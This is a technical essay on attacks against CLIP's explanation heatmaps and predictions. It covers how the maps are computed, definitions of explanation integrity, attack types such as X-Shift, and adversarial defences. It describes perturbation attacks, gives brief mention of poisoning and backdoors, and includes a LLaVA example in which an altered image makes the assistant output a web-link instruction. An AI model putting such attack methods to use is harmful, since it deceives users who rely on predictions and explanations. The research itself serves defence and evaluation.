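# Attacks on the explanations of CLIP models: why robust predictions do not guarantee trustworthy explanation maps

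## How CLIP scores an image and how its explanation maps are made

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released the first version in January 2021. Developers have since used it for image search and classification, and in larger systems such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, which encodes users' prompts with CLIP's text network.

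A CLIP score is a single number that does not show which parts of the image produced it. Researchers therefore use explanation maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which regions of the image mattered for a given image-text score. An attacker can alter the image's pixels to try to change the score, the map, or both. Whether the attacker can change one without the other depends on how the network computes the score and how the explanation method derives a map from it.

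### The score

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the two lists have the same length. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles:

$$\cos(I,T)=\frac{I\cdot T}{\lVert I\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how the two encoders learn together from pairs of images and captions (400 million of them, collected from the internet). A batch of N pairs gives N² similarities, and only N of these belong to true pairs. Training pushes the true ones up and the others down by minimising

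$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s\,c_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s\,c_{ji}}}\right]$$

where c_ij is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The first term treats all the captions in the batch as candidates for image i, and the second treats all the images as candidates for caption i. The multiplier s is a learned number with a cap of 100. Nothing in the loss concerns position. A caption belongs to a whole image, and the network never receives any information about which pixels show the dog.

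The trained model can classify images into categories it was not trained to tell apart (zero-shot classification). The user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. To get probabilities, the user multiplies the similarities by s and applies the softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. In the released models s is about 100, and the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* repository describes the outputs as cosine similarities times 100.

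That factor turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability. In the repository's first example, an image gets 99.3% for "a diagram", 0.4% for "a dog" and 0.3% for "a cat". From these figures, the cosine similarity for "a diagram" works out to be only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog". Without the factor, the three probabilities would have been roughly 35%, 33% and 33%. In the second example, a picture scores 65% for "snake" and 12% for "turtle", although their cosine similarities differ by less than 0.02.

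The image encoder comes in several sizes. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer that takes images of 224×224 pixels and cuts them into squares of 32×32, so that one image becomes a 7×7 grid of 49 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a "token") and adds a fiftieth, the class token, which starts out with no image content of its own. The 50 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, in which tokens take in information from one another, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token separately. For self-attention the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The class token then receives a weighted sum of all the values,

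$$o_{cls}=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{cls}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{C}}\right)v_i$$

where C is the length of the vectors. After the twelfth layer a linear projection turns the class token's output into the 512 numbers of the image embedding. The score depends on that output alone: as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, point out, the final outputs of the 49 patches play no part in it.

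### Patch-text similarity and the highlighted background

The simplest method for making a map uses those 49 patch outputs anyway. It passes each one through the projection meant for the class token and computes the cosine similarity between the result and the text embedding. The 49 similarities form a 7×7 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and rescales so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Because of the rescaling, a grid of nearly equal similarities can look as vivid as one with a real peak.

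On raw CLIP, these maps often highlight the background more than the named object, so a map for "dog" may be warmer on the grass than on the dog. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, tested five CLIP image encoders on four collections of photographs in which annotators had outlined the objects. For each map, they subtracted the average value outside the named object from the average value inside it, which gives a score between −100% and 100%. The score was negative for every encoder on every collection, and for ViT-B/32 it lay between −17.7% and −24.1%.

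Li and colleagues trace the reversal to self-attention. Queries and keys come from separately learned parameters, and training has no local supervision to make them link patches that show the same thing. In the network's last layer, the patch that best matched the text often drew heavily on patches from the opposite region (object or background). The feed-forward steps worsened the reversal. The last one produced features whose similarity to the correct label was only 0.12, lower than the average for wrong labels.

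Their correction, CLIP Surgery, needs no retraining. It compares values with values instead of queries with keys, so that each patch draws mostly on itself and on patches that resemble it, and it leaves out the feed-forward steps. The altered layers run on a second path beside the original network, which is unchanged. Li and colleagues had also noticed that an empty text produces nearly the same scattered hot spots as a real label, so they counter the spots by subtracting the features that all the labels share. With ViT-B/32, the contrast between object and background rose to between 31% and 41%. Most of the gain seems to come from changing the last layer's attention. On one of the collections, with ViT-B/16 (a version of the encoder with smaller, 16×16-pixel patches), that change moved the contrast from −16.7% to 29.1%, and the full method reached 34.3%. Researchers still use the technique.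 *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), for example, applies it to the last six layers of a vision model to explain encoders of geographical location.

The cause of this reversal is less certain than the reversal itself. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had already reported it and attributed it to the pooling module, which condenses the image's features into one embedding. One of the paper's remedies, RCLIP, reverses CLIP's map. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, RCLIP raised the overlap with the outlined objects from 17% to 37% on one collection with ViT-B/16, so the raw map does contain information about where the object is, but with the sign reversed. CLIP Surgery reached 56%, which favours attention as the cause but does not rule out pooling.

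However, testing maps against outlines rewards those that match what a person would mark. If CLIP recognises boats partly by the water around them, a map that highlights the water is accurate but scores lower. CLIP Surgery also produces its clean maps through a path that the original score doesn't use. Its results are strong evidence that the maps look right to people, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model uses.

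### Deleting, inserting and masking

Tests of faithfulness alter the image. *RISE* (2018) proposed two for image classifiers in general. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records how quickly the model's score for the category falls. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the score falls steeply and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a fast rise and a large area.

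Zhao and colleagues adapted both tests to CLIP. They removed or added 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and averaged the classification accuracy across the steps. The final score is the insertion average minus the deletion average, so better maps score higher. A random pixel order would probably score below zero, because the procedure stops halfway and the deletion images always keep at least as many pixels as the insertion images have gained. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the sign of the score.

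Another problem with these tests is that they feed the model images unlike anything a camera takes. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it at first, while insertion starts from a black image. The paper also notes that insertion favours spread-out maps. Both tests average over ordinary photographs, so a good result does not show how the map behaves on an image that someone has altered to mislead.

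Removing pixels can also produce a map. RISE covers random parts of the image, runs the model on each masked copy and averages the masks, weighting each by the score its copy received. Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high appear in warm colors. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, but it is slow. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, count 8,001 runs of the model for a single RISE map. RISE may also work poorly on CLIP. Zhao and colleagues judged its maps the worst of those they compared by eye, although they left it out of their faithfulness measurements because of the computation required.

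### Gradient weighting

Grad-ECLIP, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from the score and works back. A gradient tells how much the score would change if some quantity inside the network changed slightly. Since the class token's attention output in the last layer is a weighted sum of value vectors, one per token, a patch's contribution to the score is approximately its value vector, times the attention weight it received, times the gradient of the score with respect to that output. The heat at patch i is

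$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}[c]},\qquad \lambda_i=\Phi(q_{cls}\cdot k_i)$$

Here S is the image-text score, and c indexes the entries ("channels") of the vectors. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so only the patches that raise the score remain. The function Φ rescales the query-key products to lie between 0 and 1.

The derivation uses the softmax weights at that point. Zhao and colleagues replaced them because CLIP's softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few patches, and the resulting map looked no better than raw attention. They also run the last layer with one attention head instead of CLIP's several parallel heads. Grad-ECLIP is therefore also an approximation, though it stays closer to the computation behind the score than patch-text similarity does.

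On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, with the true category as the text, Grad-ECLIP's deletion average was 0.246 and CLIP Surgery's was 0.312 (lower is better). Their insertion averages were nearly equal, at 0.384 and 0.383. Zhao and colleagues attribute the deletion gap to CLIP Surgery giving almost the whole object the same high value, so that the test does not remove the decisive pixels first. They also ran the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of a map falls on the named object. It did so 89% of the time for Grad-ECLIP and 58% for CLIP Surgery. They rightly class this as a test of localisation, separate from faithfulness.

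Zhao and colleagues also tested the maps with 34 participants, who saw images with two captions each and guessed which caption CLIP would score higher. Their accuracy was 67.6% without maps and 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 appears to be one-sided. Everyone did the round without maps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Relevance propagation

Another family of methods follows attention through all the layers. It keeps a table R whose entry for two tokens records how much the first has drawn on the second so far. At the start every token consists only of itself, so R is the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it:

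$$R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

The matrix Ā holds the layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. After the last layer, the row for the class token gives the map, with one number per patch. In the oldest version, Attention Rollout, Ā contains plain attention weights, so the map for an image is the same regardless of the text. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) makes the map specific to a particular output by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient and keeping only the positive products.

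The update adds its two terms with equal weight. The first, R, represents what a token carries past the attention step unchanged, and the second represents what it takes in from other tokens. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), this equal weighting can distort the result. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, they weight each term by its estimated importance instead. Zhao and colleagues found that this family of methods produced scattered and confusing maps on CLIP, and they suspect the cause is the same sparse attention that led them to drop the softmax.

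The table gives the measurements by Zhao and colleagues for one example of each kind of map, with ViT-B/16 for the quality scores.

| Kind of map | Example | What it reads | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-text similarity | CLIP Surgery | Patch features from an altered path | 0.070 | 0.58 | 2.94 |
| Gradient weighting | Grad-ECLIP | Last-layer values and the gradient of the score | 0.137 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
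| Relevance propagation | Method of Chefer and colleagues | Attention weights and their gradients, all layers | 0.025 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Masking | RISE | Scores of masked copies | not measured | not measured | 6.24 |

Patch-text similarity is still used despite the middling figures, partly because it needs no gradients. Khan and Lee compare each patch with each word of the text and average the maps over 25 slightly shifted copies of the image. CLIP's global score uses neither the final patch outputs nor the outputs for individual words, so the result is hardly the breakdown of that score they present it as. They also call their pointing-game result of 0.775 the best so far, but their comparison table omits Grad-ECLIP, which had reached 0.89 on the same dataset with a finer grid of patches.

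### Perturbations, budgets and access

All the measurements so far concern images that nobody has tampered with. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixels, and submits x + δ in place of the image x. The budget ε limits how far any one pixel value may move:

$$\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

A common choice is ε = 4/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this limit a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. People seldom notice a change of that size. But a 224×224 image in three colours has 150,528 such values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one so that their effects add up.

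How the attacker finds those directions depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of any chosen quantity with respect to the pixels. The usual procedure, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that serves the attacker's goal and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The chosen quantity may be the score of a wrong category, or the heat in one corner of a map if the attacker knows which method draws the map and gradients can pass through that method.

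An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and observe the outputs. They can either estimate useful directions from many queries or craft the perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers. For CLIP, black-box and white-box access differ little in practice because OpenAI publishes the weights. An attacker who learns that a product runs an unmodified released model can download an identical copy and prepare the attack on it.

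## Prediction robustness and explanation integrity as separate properties

A perturbation within the budget can change CLIP's prediction, its explanation map, both or neither. Let F(x) be the category the model picks for an image x, and let h(x) be the explanation map for that category's text. The model has prediction robustness around x, for a budget ε, if

$$F(x+\delta)=F(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

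The map h does not appear in this condition. It can hold for a model whose maps an attacker can rearrange at will.

Explanation integrity means that an attacker cannot make the map misrepresent what the prediction depends on. A formal definition requires a distance d between maps, and a simple choice is 1 minus the top-k overlap. For example, with k = 10, suppose two 49-patch maps share 6 of their 10 highest-scoring patches. Their top tens contain 14 different patches in total, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, and the distance is 0.57.

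One also needs a reference, u(x), which is the map a perfect explanation method would draw: it gives each patch's real contribution to the prediction. The error of the map at x is then d(h(x), u(x)). The explanation has integrity around x, up to a tolerance η, if no perturbation within the budget raises that error by more than η:

$$d\big(h(x+\delta),u(x+\delta)\big)\le d\big(h(x),u(x)\big)+\eta$$

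This condition compares the new map with what the model uses on the altered image, and not with the old map.

Nobody can observe u directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the choice among criteria needs justification, which can come from the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose, or the purpose of disclosing it. People use an explanation map to learn which regions the score depends on, and that purpose favours proxies that alter regions and record the score.

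An explanation can also err by missing important features or by marking unimportant ones as important. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey, finds that some definitions of faithfulness count only the first error, some only the second, and some both. An attacker can aim for either error, by lowering the map's values in a region the model uses or raising them in one it ignores. Under top-k overlap, the two errors occur together, because a patch can enter the top k only if another one leaves.

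### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

A map is more faithful the smaller the error d(h(x), u(x)) is, whether or not anyone has tampered with the image. Plausibility depends on the viewer, not on u. A map is stable if small changes to the image change it only a little, so that d(h(x+δ), h(x)) stays below some limit. Faithfulness, plausibility and stability all differ from explanation integrity, and a map can have one without another.

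A faithful map can be implausible. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. A map that highlighted only the watermark would describe that classifier correctly but look absurd to anyone expecting a horse. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document and then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model gave the same answer on 64.0% of the samples. In many of those cases, a faithful explanation would have to give the question little weight, which few readers would find convincing.

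A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. In fairwashing, for example, a company makes decisions with a biased model but takes the explanations from a separate, unbiased one. The explanations look reasonable, but they don't describe the model that made the decisions.

An explanation method can easily be stable without having integrity. A method that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its map. But if a perturbation makes the model rely on a corner instead, the map's error rises, and the method lacks integrity. A method can also be faithful on ordinary photographs, and do well in deletion tests on them, but still lack integrity because an attacker can prepare images on which it fails.

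Papers disagree somewhat about how independent these properties are in practice. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. A map that always highlights the centre is robust but ignores the model, so robustness cannot be sufficient for faithfulness, though the argument may still hold among methods that do respond to the model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines the robustness of the model itself, using training data that contained a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer but isn't what the model should learn. One training method made models more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations. The paper concludes that neither robustness nor plausibility is enough to infer fidelity, at least in this controlled setting.

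### Types of attack

The most detailed classification of attacks on explanations is Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security), which sorts attacks by what the attacker does to the prediction and to the explanation. Noppel's dissertation adds attacks that ignore the prediction.

| Attack | Prediction | Map | A possible purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
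| Prediction-preserving | Kept | Altered | Make a correct answer look badly founded |
| Explanation-preserving | Altered | Kept | Hide an attack on the prediction |
| Dual | Altered | Altered | Give a wrong answer a map that supports it |
| Explanation-only | Ignored | Altered | Spoil the map, whatever happens to the answer |

X-Shift, the attack on CLIP introduced in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), changes the model's explanation map while preserving its prediction.

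Each type corresponds to a quantity that the attacker minimises. For a prediction-preserving attack, with x' for the altered image, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(x',F(x)\big)+A\big(h(x')\big)$$

The first term grows as the model's probability for the original category falls, and A measures how far the map still is from what the attacker wants. An explanation-preserving attacker replaces A with the distance to the clean map and replaces the first term with one that rewards a wrong category. (For explanation-only attacks, the dissertation prints a formula that would keep the map as it was, presumably a misprint.)

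An attack on the prediction is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong category and untargeted if any wrong category will do. For maps, Noppel distinguishes three scopes:

- In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one fixed map m, such as a bright square, and minimises d(h(x'), m) for every image.
- In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the new map to be as different as possible from the clean one and minimises 1/d(h(x'), h(x)).
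- In a semitargeted attack, the attacker computes a separate target for each image from its clean map, for instance by swapping hot and cold regions.

Semitargeted attacks matter when the attacker can alter only a small part of the image. That part would normally appear as a hot spot in the explanation map and reveal the attack, so the attacker can choose a target map that shows low relevance there and is otherwise unchanged. For a single image, a semitargeted attack is the same as a targeted one. Noppel also suggests testing targeted attacks with the clean map of another, randomly chosen image as the target, which guarantees that the method could plausibly produce the target map.

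Besides changes to the image, Noppel's scheme covers changes to the training data, the model and the whole system that returns predictions and explanations. The original paper discussed training data under attacks on the model, while the dissertation treats it separately. The formal definitions above apply to altered images. F, h and u may all change together if the attacker replaces the model, so the comparison must be with the system the user believes is running.

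### Several meanings of robust explanations

Noppel and Wressnegger also compared what researchers mean when they call explanations robust. They express each meaning as a rule: for every pair of images that meets a restriction, the two maps must satisfy a constraint. The restriction may be that the images are close together, that they get the same category, or both, or there may be none. The constraint takes one of three forms:

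$$h(x)=h(x'),\qquad d\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\le\eta,\qquad d\big(h(x),h(x')\big)\le K\,d_X(x,x')$$

The maps must be identical, differ by at most a fixed amount, or differ by at most K times the distance d_X between the images (a Lipschitz condition). The full definitions also ignore differences in overall scale between maps, since software usually rescales them for display. Combining the four restrictions with these three constraints gives twelve notions, each of which can hold around one image or for all images.

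The notions form a hierarchy because some imply others. Removing a restriction on which pairs a notion covers makes it stricter. A notion that requires all maps to be identical whatever the images is too strict to be useful, because the maps then carry no information. A Lipschitz condition on nearby images implies a fixed limit on how much their maps can differ. With K = 10 and images at most 4/255 apart, the maps can differ by at most 40/255, or about 0.16. A fixed limit does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because it lets the maps of two almost identical images differ by the full 0.16, far more than the Lipschitz condition allows.

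If a Lipschitz condition holds for all nearby pairs of images, it also holds for distant pairs, provided that the space of images has no gaps, because one can go from one image to the other in short steps and add up the changes. This argument can fail when the condition applies only to images of the same category, because an image halfway between two images of dogs may not count as a dog.

Noppel and Wressnegger report as a central finding that authors use the same key phrase for different notions. Their example is "attributional robustness". Wang and colleagues use the term for a Lipschitz condition that applies regardless of category, while Ivankay and colleagues use it for a fixed limit that applies only to nearby images of the same category. A system can therefore be attributionally robust in Ivankay's sense even if its explanation map changes sharply whenever the category changes. Wang's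 condition would limit that change.

Some notions of robustness also conflict. Ensuring that maps stay similar as long as the predicted category does counters prediction-preserving attacks, but not dual attacks, which change both the map and the category. If the defender instead requires similar maps for all nearby images, this helps an explanation-preserving attacker, because the map is then certain to look normal after the prediction has flipped. Requiring the map to change whenever the category does helps an untargeted dual attacker, who then gets an altered map without extra effort. Noppel leaves open how far such conflicts extend.

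The conflict arises because all twelve notions compare one map with another, and none compares a map with u, what the model uses. If maps were compared with u, the same requirement would apply for every attacker: the map should change by as much as the model's reliance does. This is difficult in practice because a defender can compute the distance between two maps but can only estimate a map's distance to u.

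### A map that was already wrong, and a flip that leaves the map in place

If d obeys the triangle inequality, as the top-k distance does, there is a limit to what a moved map can prove. Write x' for the altered image. Then

$$d\big(h(x'),u(x')\big)\ge d\big(h(x'),h(x)\big)-d\big(h(x),u(x)\big)-d\big(u(x),u(x')\big)$$

The map's error after the attack is at least how far the map moved, minus its error before the attack, minus how much the model's reliance shifted. If the map moved by 0.6, its error before the attack was 0.1 and the model's reliance shifted by 0.1, the new map's error is at least 0.4. If the reliance shifted by 0.5 instead, the lower bound is zero, and the new map could be entirely correct.

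An explanation map can be wrong before any attack. For example, a map from raw CLIP may put the heat for "dog" on the grass when the score depends on the dog. A perturbation that moves the heat from the grass to the sky changes the map a great deal without making it less faithful, and one that moves the heat to the dog improves it. Neither violates explanation integrity. A map whose error is already at the maximum always has integrity, because no attacker can make it worse. Integrity is therefore valuable only in a map that is faithful to begin with.

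To measure how far their attack moves an explanation map, Babadi and Karimipour compare the patches with the highest values before and after the attack. They describe the clean patch-text similarity maps as faithful, but those maps come from outputs that CLIP's image-text score does not use, so their faithfulness needs separate evidence.

A prediction can also flip while the explanation map stays in place. Prediction robustness has then failed, but whether explanation integrity has failed depends on what caused the flip. If a perturbation of a dog's fur changes the prediction from "dog" to "wolf" and the map still highlights the animal, the map is correct because the model still relies on the animal. If a small sticker in the corner changes the prediction from "dog" to "toaster" and the map still highlights the dog, the map is wrong because the model now relies on the sticker. A stability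 test gives the same result in both cases because the map doesn't move in either.

### The "honest report" objection

The hardest case for the definition is a perturbation that keeps the prediction but changes which regions the model uses. A moved map may then be an honest report on a different input. Ju and colleagues raised this objection against a whole line of research that had called explanation methods fragile because small changes to the input altered the explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

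1. A faithful explanation has to change when the model comes to rely on different parts of its input.
2. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reliance, because a classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few categories. With two categories, even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.
3. Changes that people hardly notice can greatly alter a network's calculation, as attacks on predictions demonstrate.
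4. An attack that moves the explanation and keeps the prediction may therefore have changed what the model relies on.
5. So the movement alone does not show that the explanation is false or the method unreliable.

To support the second premise, Ju and colleagues needed to see what a model relies on without using an explanation method, since the reliability of those methods was in dispute. They built a text model in which one part selects some of the words and the other classifies the text from those words alone. For film reviews, the model selected 20% of the words and classified 85.6% of the sentences correctly as positive or negative.

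They then replaced words with close substitutes, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selected words as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the reviews had a version for which the model made the same prediction from entirely different selected words, even counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% replaced, the share was 50.5%.

The experiment proves that this can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often it happens in CLIP. Ju and colleagues searched for the most extreme cases, in a model that had to discard most of its input. CLIP's class token can draw on every patch at once, so its reliance on them may shift more gradually.

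In examples shown by Babadi and Karimipour, RISE maps also change under X-Shift, which hints that the score has come to depend on different regions. RISE works from scores alone, so a real change in its map would mean that this had happened. However, Babadi and Karimipour consider these maps diffuse and of low fidelity on both clean and attacked images, and the random masks add variation of their own.

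The objection shows that a map can move without becoming false, but it gives no reason to infer that the moved map is true. Its first premise is also about faithful explanations, whereas the heat in a patch-text similarity map could move even if everything that contributes to CLIP's score stayed the same.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test of whether predictions and explanations are tied together, which Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed for explanations written in words. The test adds random noise of increasing strength to the input and checks whether the predicted labels and the explanations become unstable at similar noise levels. Applied to maps, it would count against a method whose maps become unstable while the predictions hold. But a label can stay the same while the calculation behind it changes, which weakens the test. Random noise is also a poor substitute for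 a perturbation that an attacker has chosen.

Deleting the newly highlighted region is a more direct test. Suppose CLIP predicts "bench" for a photograph, and an attack shifts the explanation map's highlight from the bench to the wall behind it. The tester covers the wall in the attacked image and records how far the "bench" score falls, then does the same with the bench. Repeating both steps on the clean image, and with random regions of the same size, gives a baseline.

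If covering the wall now lowers the score much more than it did in the clean image, and covering the bench lowers it less, the model has come to rely more on the wall and less on the bench, so the new map is accurate. If covering the wall makes little difference but covering the bench still lowers the score, the map is wrong. If covering either one alone has little effect, the tester should cover both, because each may be enough to support the score on its own.

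An attacker could still mislead the user even if the explanation map were accurate. The user would learn correctly that the model relied on the wall in this image, but could wrongly conclude that it does so in ordinary photographs. Explanation integrity would be intact, but the attacker would have changed the basis of the prediction, which neither prediction robustness nor explanation integrity protects.

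Deletion is itself a way of assigning importance, and its results depend on what replaces the deleted part, a weakness Ju and colleagues also identified. When they compared three explanation methods for text, each came out best under some way of altering the words. For images, the tester can fill the region with black, a blur or the surrounding texture, and the verdict is more reliable if it stays the same with all three. The problem is probably smaller here than when comparing explanation methods. The clean and attacked images look almost the same, so a given fill should distort both measurements in a similar way, and the verdict depends on the difference between them.

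## What CLIP security research has attacked, and why explanations were left out

Most research on CLIP's security has focused on prediction robustness. An attacker may create an adversarial example by altering an image before the model processes it. They may also add chosen examples to the training data (poisoning), sometimes to plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the image. Researchers have judged these attacks and the defences against them by labels, search results and embeddings. Before X-Shift, they seldom looked at explanation maps.

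### Adversarial examples

To attack CLIP's zero-shot classification, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the correct category less probable. Write φ(x) for the embedding of image x, t_k for the embedding of the sentence for category k, y for the correct category and s for CLIP's multiplier of about 100. The attacker maximises the loss

$$L(x+\delta,y)=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\varphi(x+\delta),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{s\cos(\varphi(x+\delta),\,t_k)}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

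The attacker may have only a small gap to close, because the cosine similarities of competing categories can differ by just a few hundredths.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, measured how attacks affect the accuracy of CLIP with ViT-B/32 on 16 image datasets. CLIP classified 64.4% of the clean images correctly, but only 4.9% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 1/255. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks that researchers use as a standard test, reduced accuracy to 0.09%.

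Mao and colleagues introduced the first defence for this setting, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2022. It is a form of adversarial training that fine-tunes the image encoder on a labelled collection such as ImageNet:

$$\min_{\varphi}\sum_i\;\max_{\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}L(x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

For each batch of images, projected gradient descent finds perturbations that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) credits Mao and colleagues with recognising that ordinary adversarial training ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the match between images and texts. TeCoA therefore keeps the texts in the loss, but it still considerably reduces accuracy on clean images.

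Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trace this cost to two features of the method. TeCoA trains only on the sentences for ImageNet's categories, so it can distort an image's similarity to any other text. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, so the length can drift during training without any penalty, and some larger systems built on CLIP use the embedding with its length intact. Their alternative, FARE, needs neither texts nor labels. It trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gives the clean one, by minimising

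$$\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\lVert\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

If two image embeddings a and b are close, their scores with any text embedding t are close too:

$$|\cos(a,t)-\cos(b,t)|\le\frac{2\lVert a-b\rVert}{\max(\lVert a\rVert,\lVert b\rVert)}$$

For example, if a and b both have length 10 and lie 0.1 apart, no score can differ by more than 0.02. Because of CLIP's multiplier, even a difference of 0.02 can change the odds between two categories by a factor of seven, so the guarantee protects a prediction only if the embeddings stay very close. It also covers only the image embedding, because neither the loss nor the inequality involves the final patch outputs, which patch-text similarity maps depend on.

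Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders inside LLaVA, an assistant that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. With the original encoder, attacks at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tests from 76.2 to 1.0. With encoders fine-tuned to resist attacks of that size, the score fell from 55.2 to 24.0 for TeCoA and from 65.0 to 26.3 for FARE. In one example, an altered photograph of a busy street caused LLaVA to output an instruction to visit a web link when it used the original encoder, but a description of the street when it used a FARE encoder.

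Yu and colleagues are unusual in using an explanation map as part of a defence. They had noticed that when an attack changed CLIP's prediction, the patch-text similarity map for the correct category often changed as well. The heat moved to another object or to the background, or it disappeared. Their method, TGA-ZSR, adds two penalties to the usual adversarial-training loss L_CE:

$$L_{CE}+\alpha\,\lVert A(x')-A_0(x)\rVert+\beta\,\lVert A(x)-A_0(x)\rVert$$

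A is the map from the model being trained, A₀ is the map from the original CLIP, and x' is the attacked image. The method averages the penalties over the images. The α term pulls the map for the attacked image towards the original CLIP's map for the clean image. The β term keeps the maps for clean images from drifting.

TGA-ZSR classified 42.1% of attacked images correctly across the 16 collections, compared with 32.5% for the best earlier method, PMG-AFT. Most of the gain came from the β term, the penalty computed only on unattacked images. In a separate comparison, the α term raised accuracy from 29.5% to 31.7%, and adding the β term raised it to 42.0%. Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR led PMG-AFT by less than 0.1 percentage points, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement against harder attacks is limited. They use the maps to train the model and show examples of how attacks move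 the original CLIP's maps, but their tables report only accuracy.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built a single perturbation, δ, that works on many images and on models the attacker has never seen. Without needing any categories, their method looks for the δ that makes each image's embedding as different as possible from its clean version, averaged over several public CLIP encoders. The largest version uses 16 encoders from a pool of 64 at each step, favouring those that δ has fooled least so far.

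Huang and colleagues then added the resulting perturbation to every test image and tested it on nine CLIP encoders from outside the pool. They define success as the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 15% counts as 75%. On average over eight image collections, X-Transfer reached 75.6%, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. The perturbation also disrupted searches that match images with captions, and it cut the captioning score of BLIP2, a system that uses a CLIP encoder, by 64.1% on one dataset.

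The perturbation budget was 12/255, three times the common choice, so the changes to the images may be easier to see. The size of the encoder pool mattered more than the rule for choosing encoders. With 16 encoders in the pool, random choice reached 66.9% and the favoured rule reached 69.2%. Increasing the pool to 64 added another six points.

In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) questioned the attacks used to train robust models. They attacked images of six kinds of animals to lower each image's similarity to a single sentence, such as "A photo of a dog". The attack lowered that similarity every time, but it lowered the similarity to fuller descriptions written by a language model for only 64.8% of the images, and some images matched the descriptions better afterward. Their method, SAFT, therefore trains on perturbations that lower the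 average similarity to five descriptions of each category.

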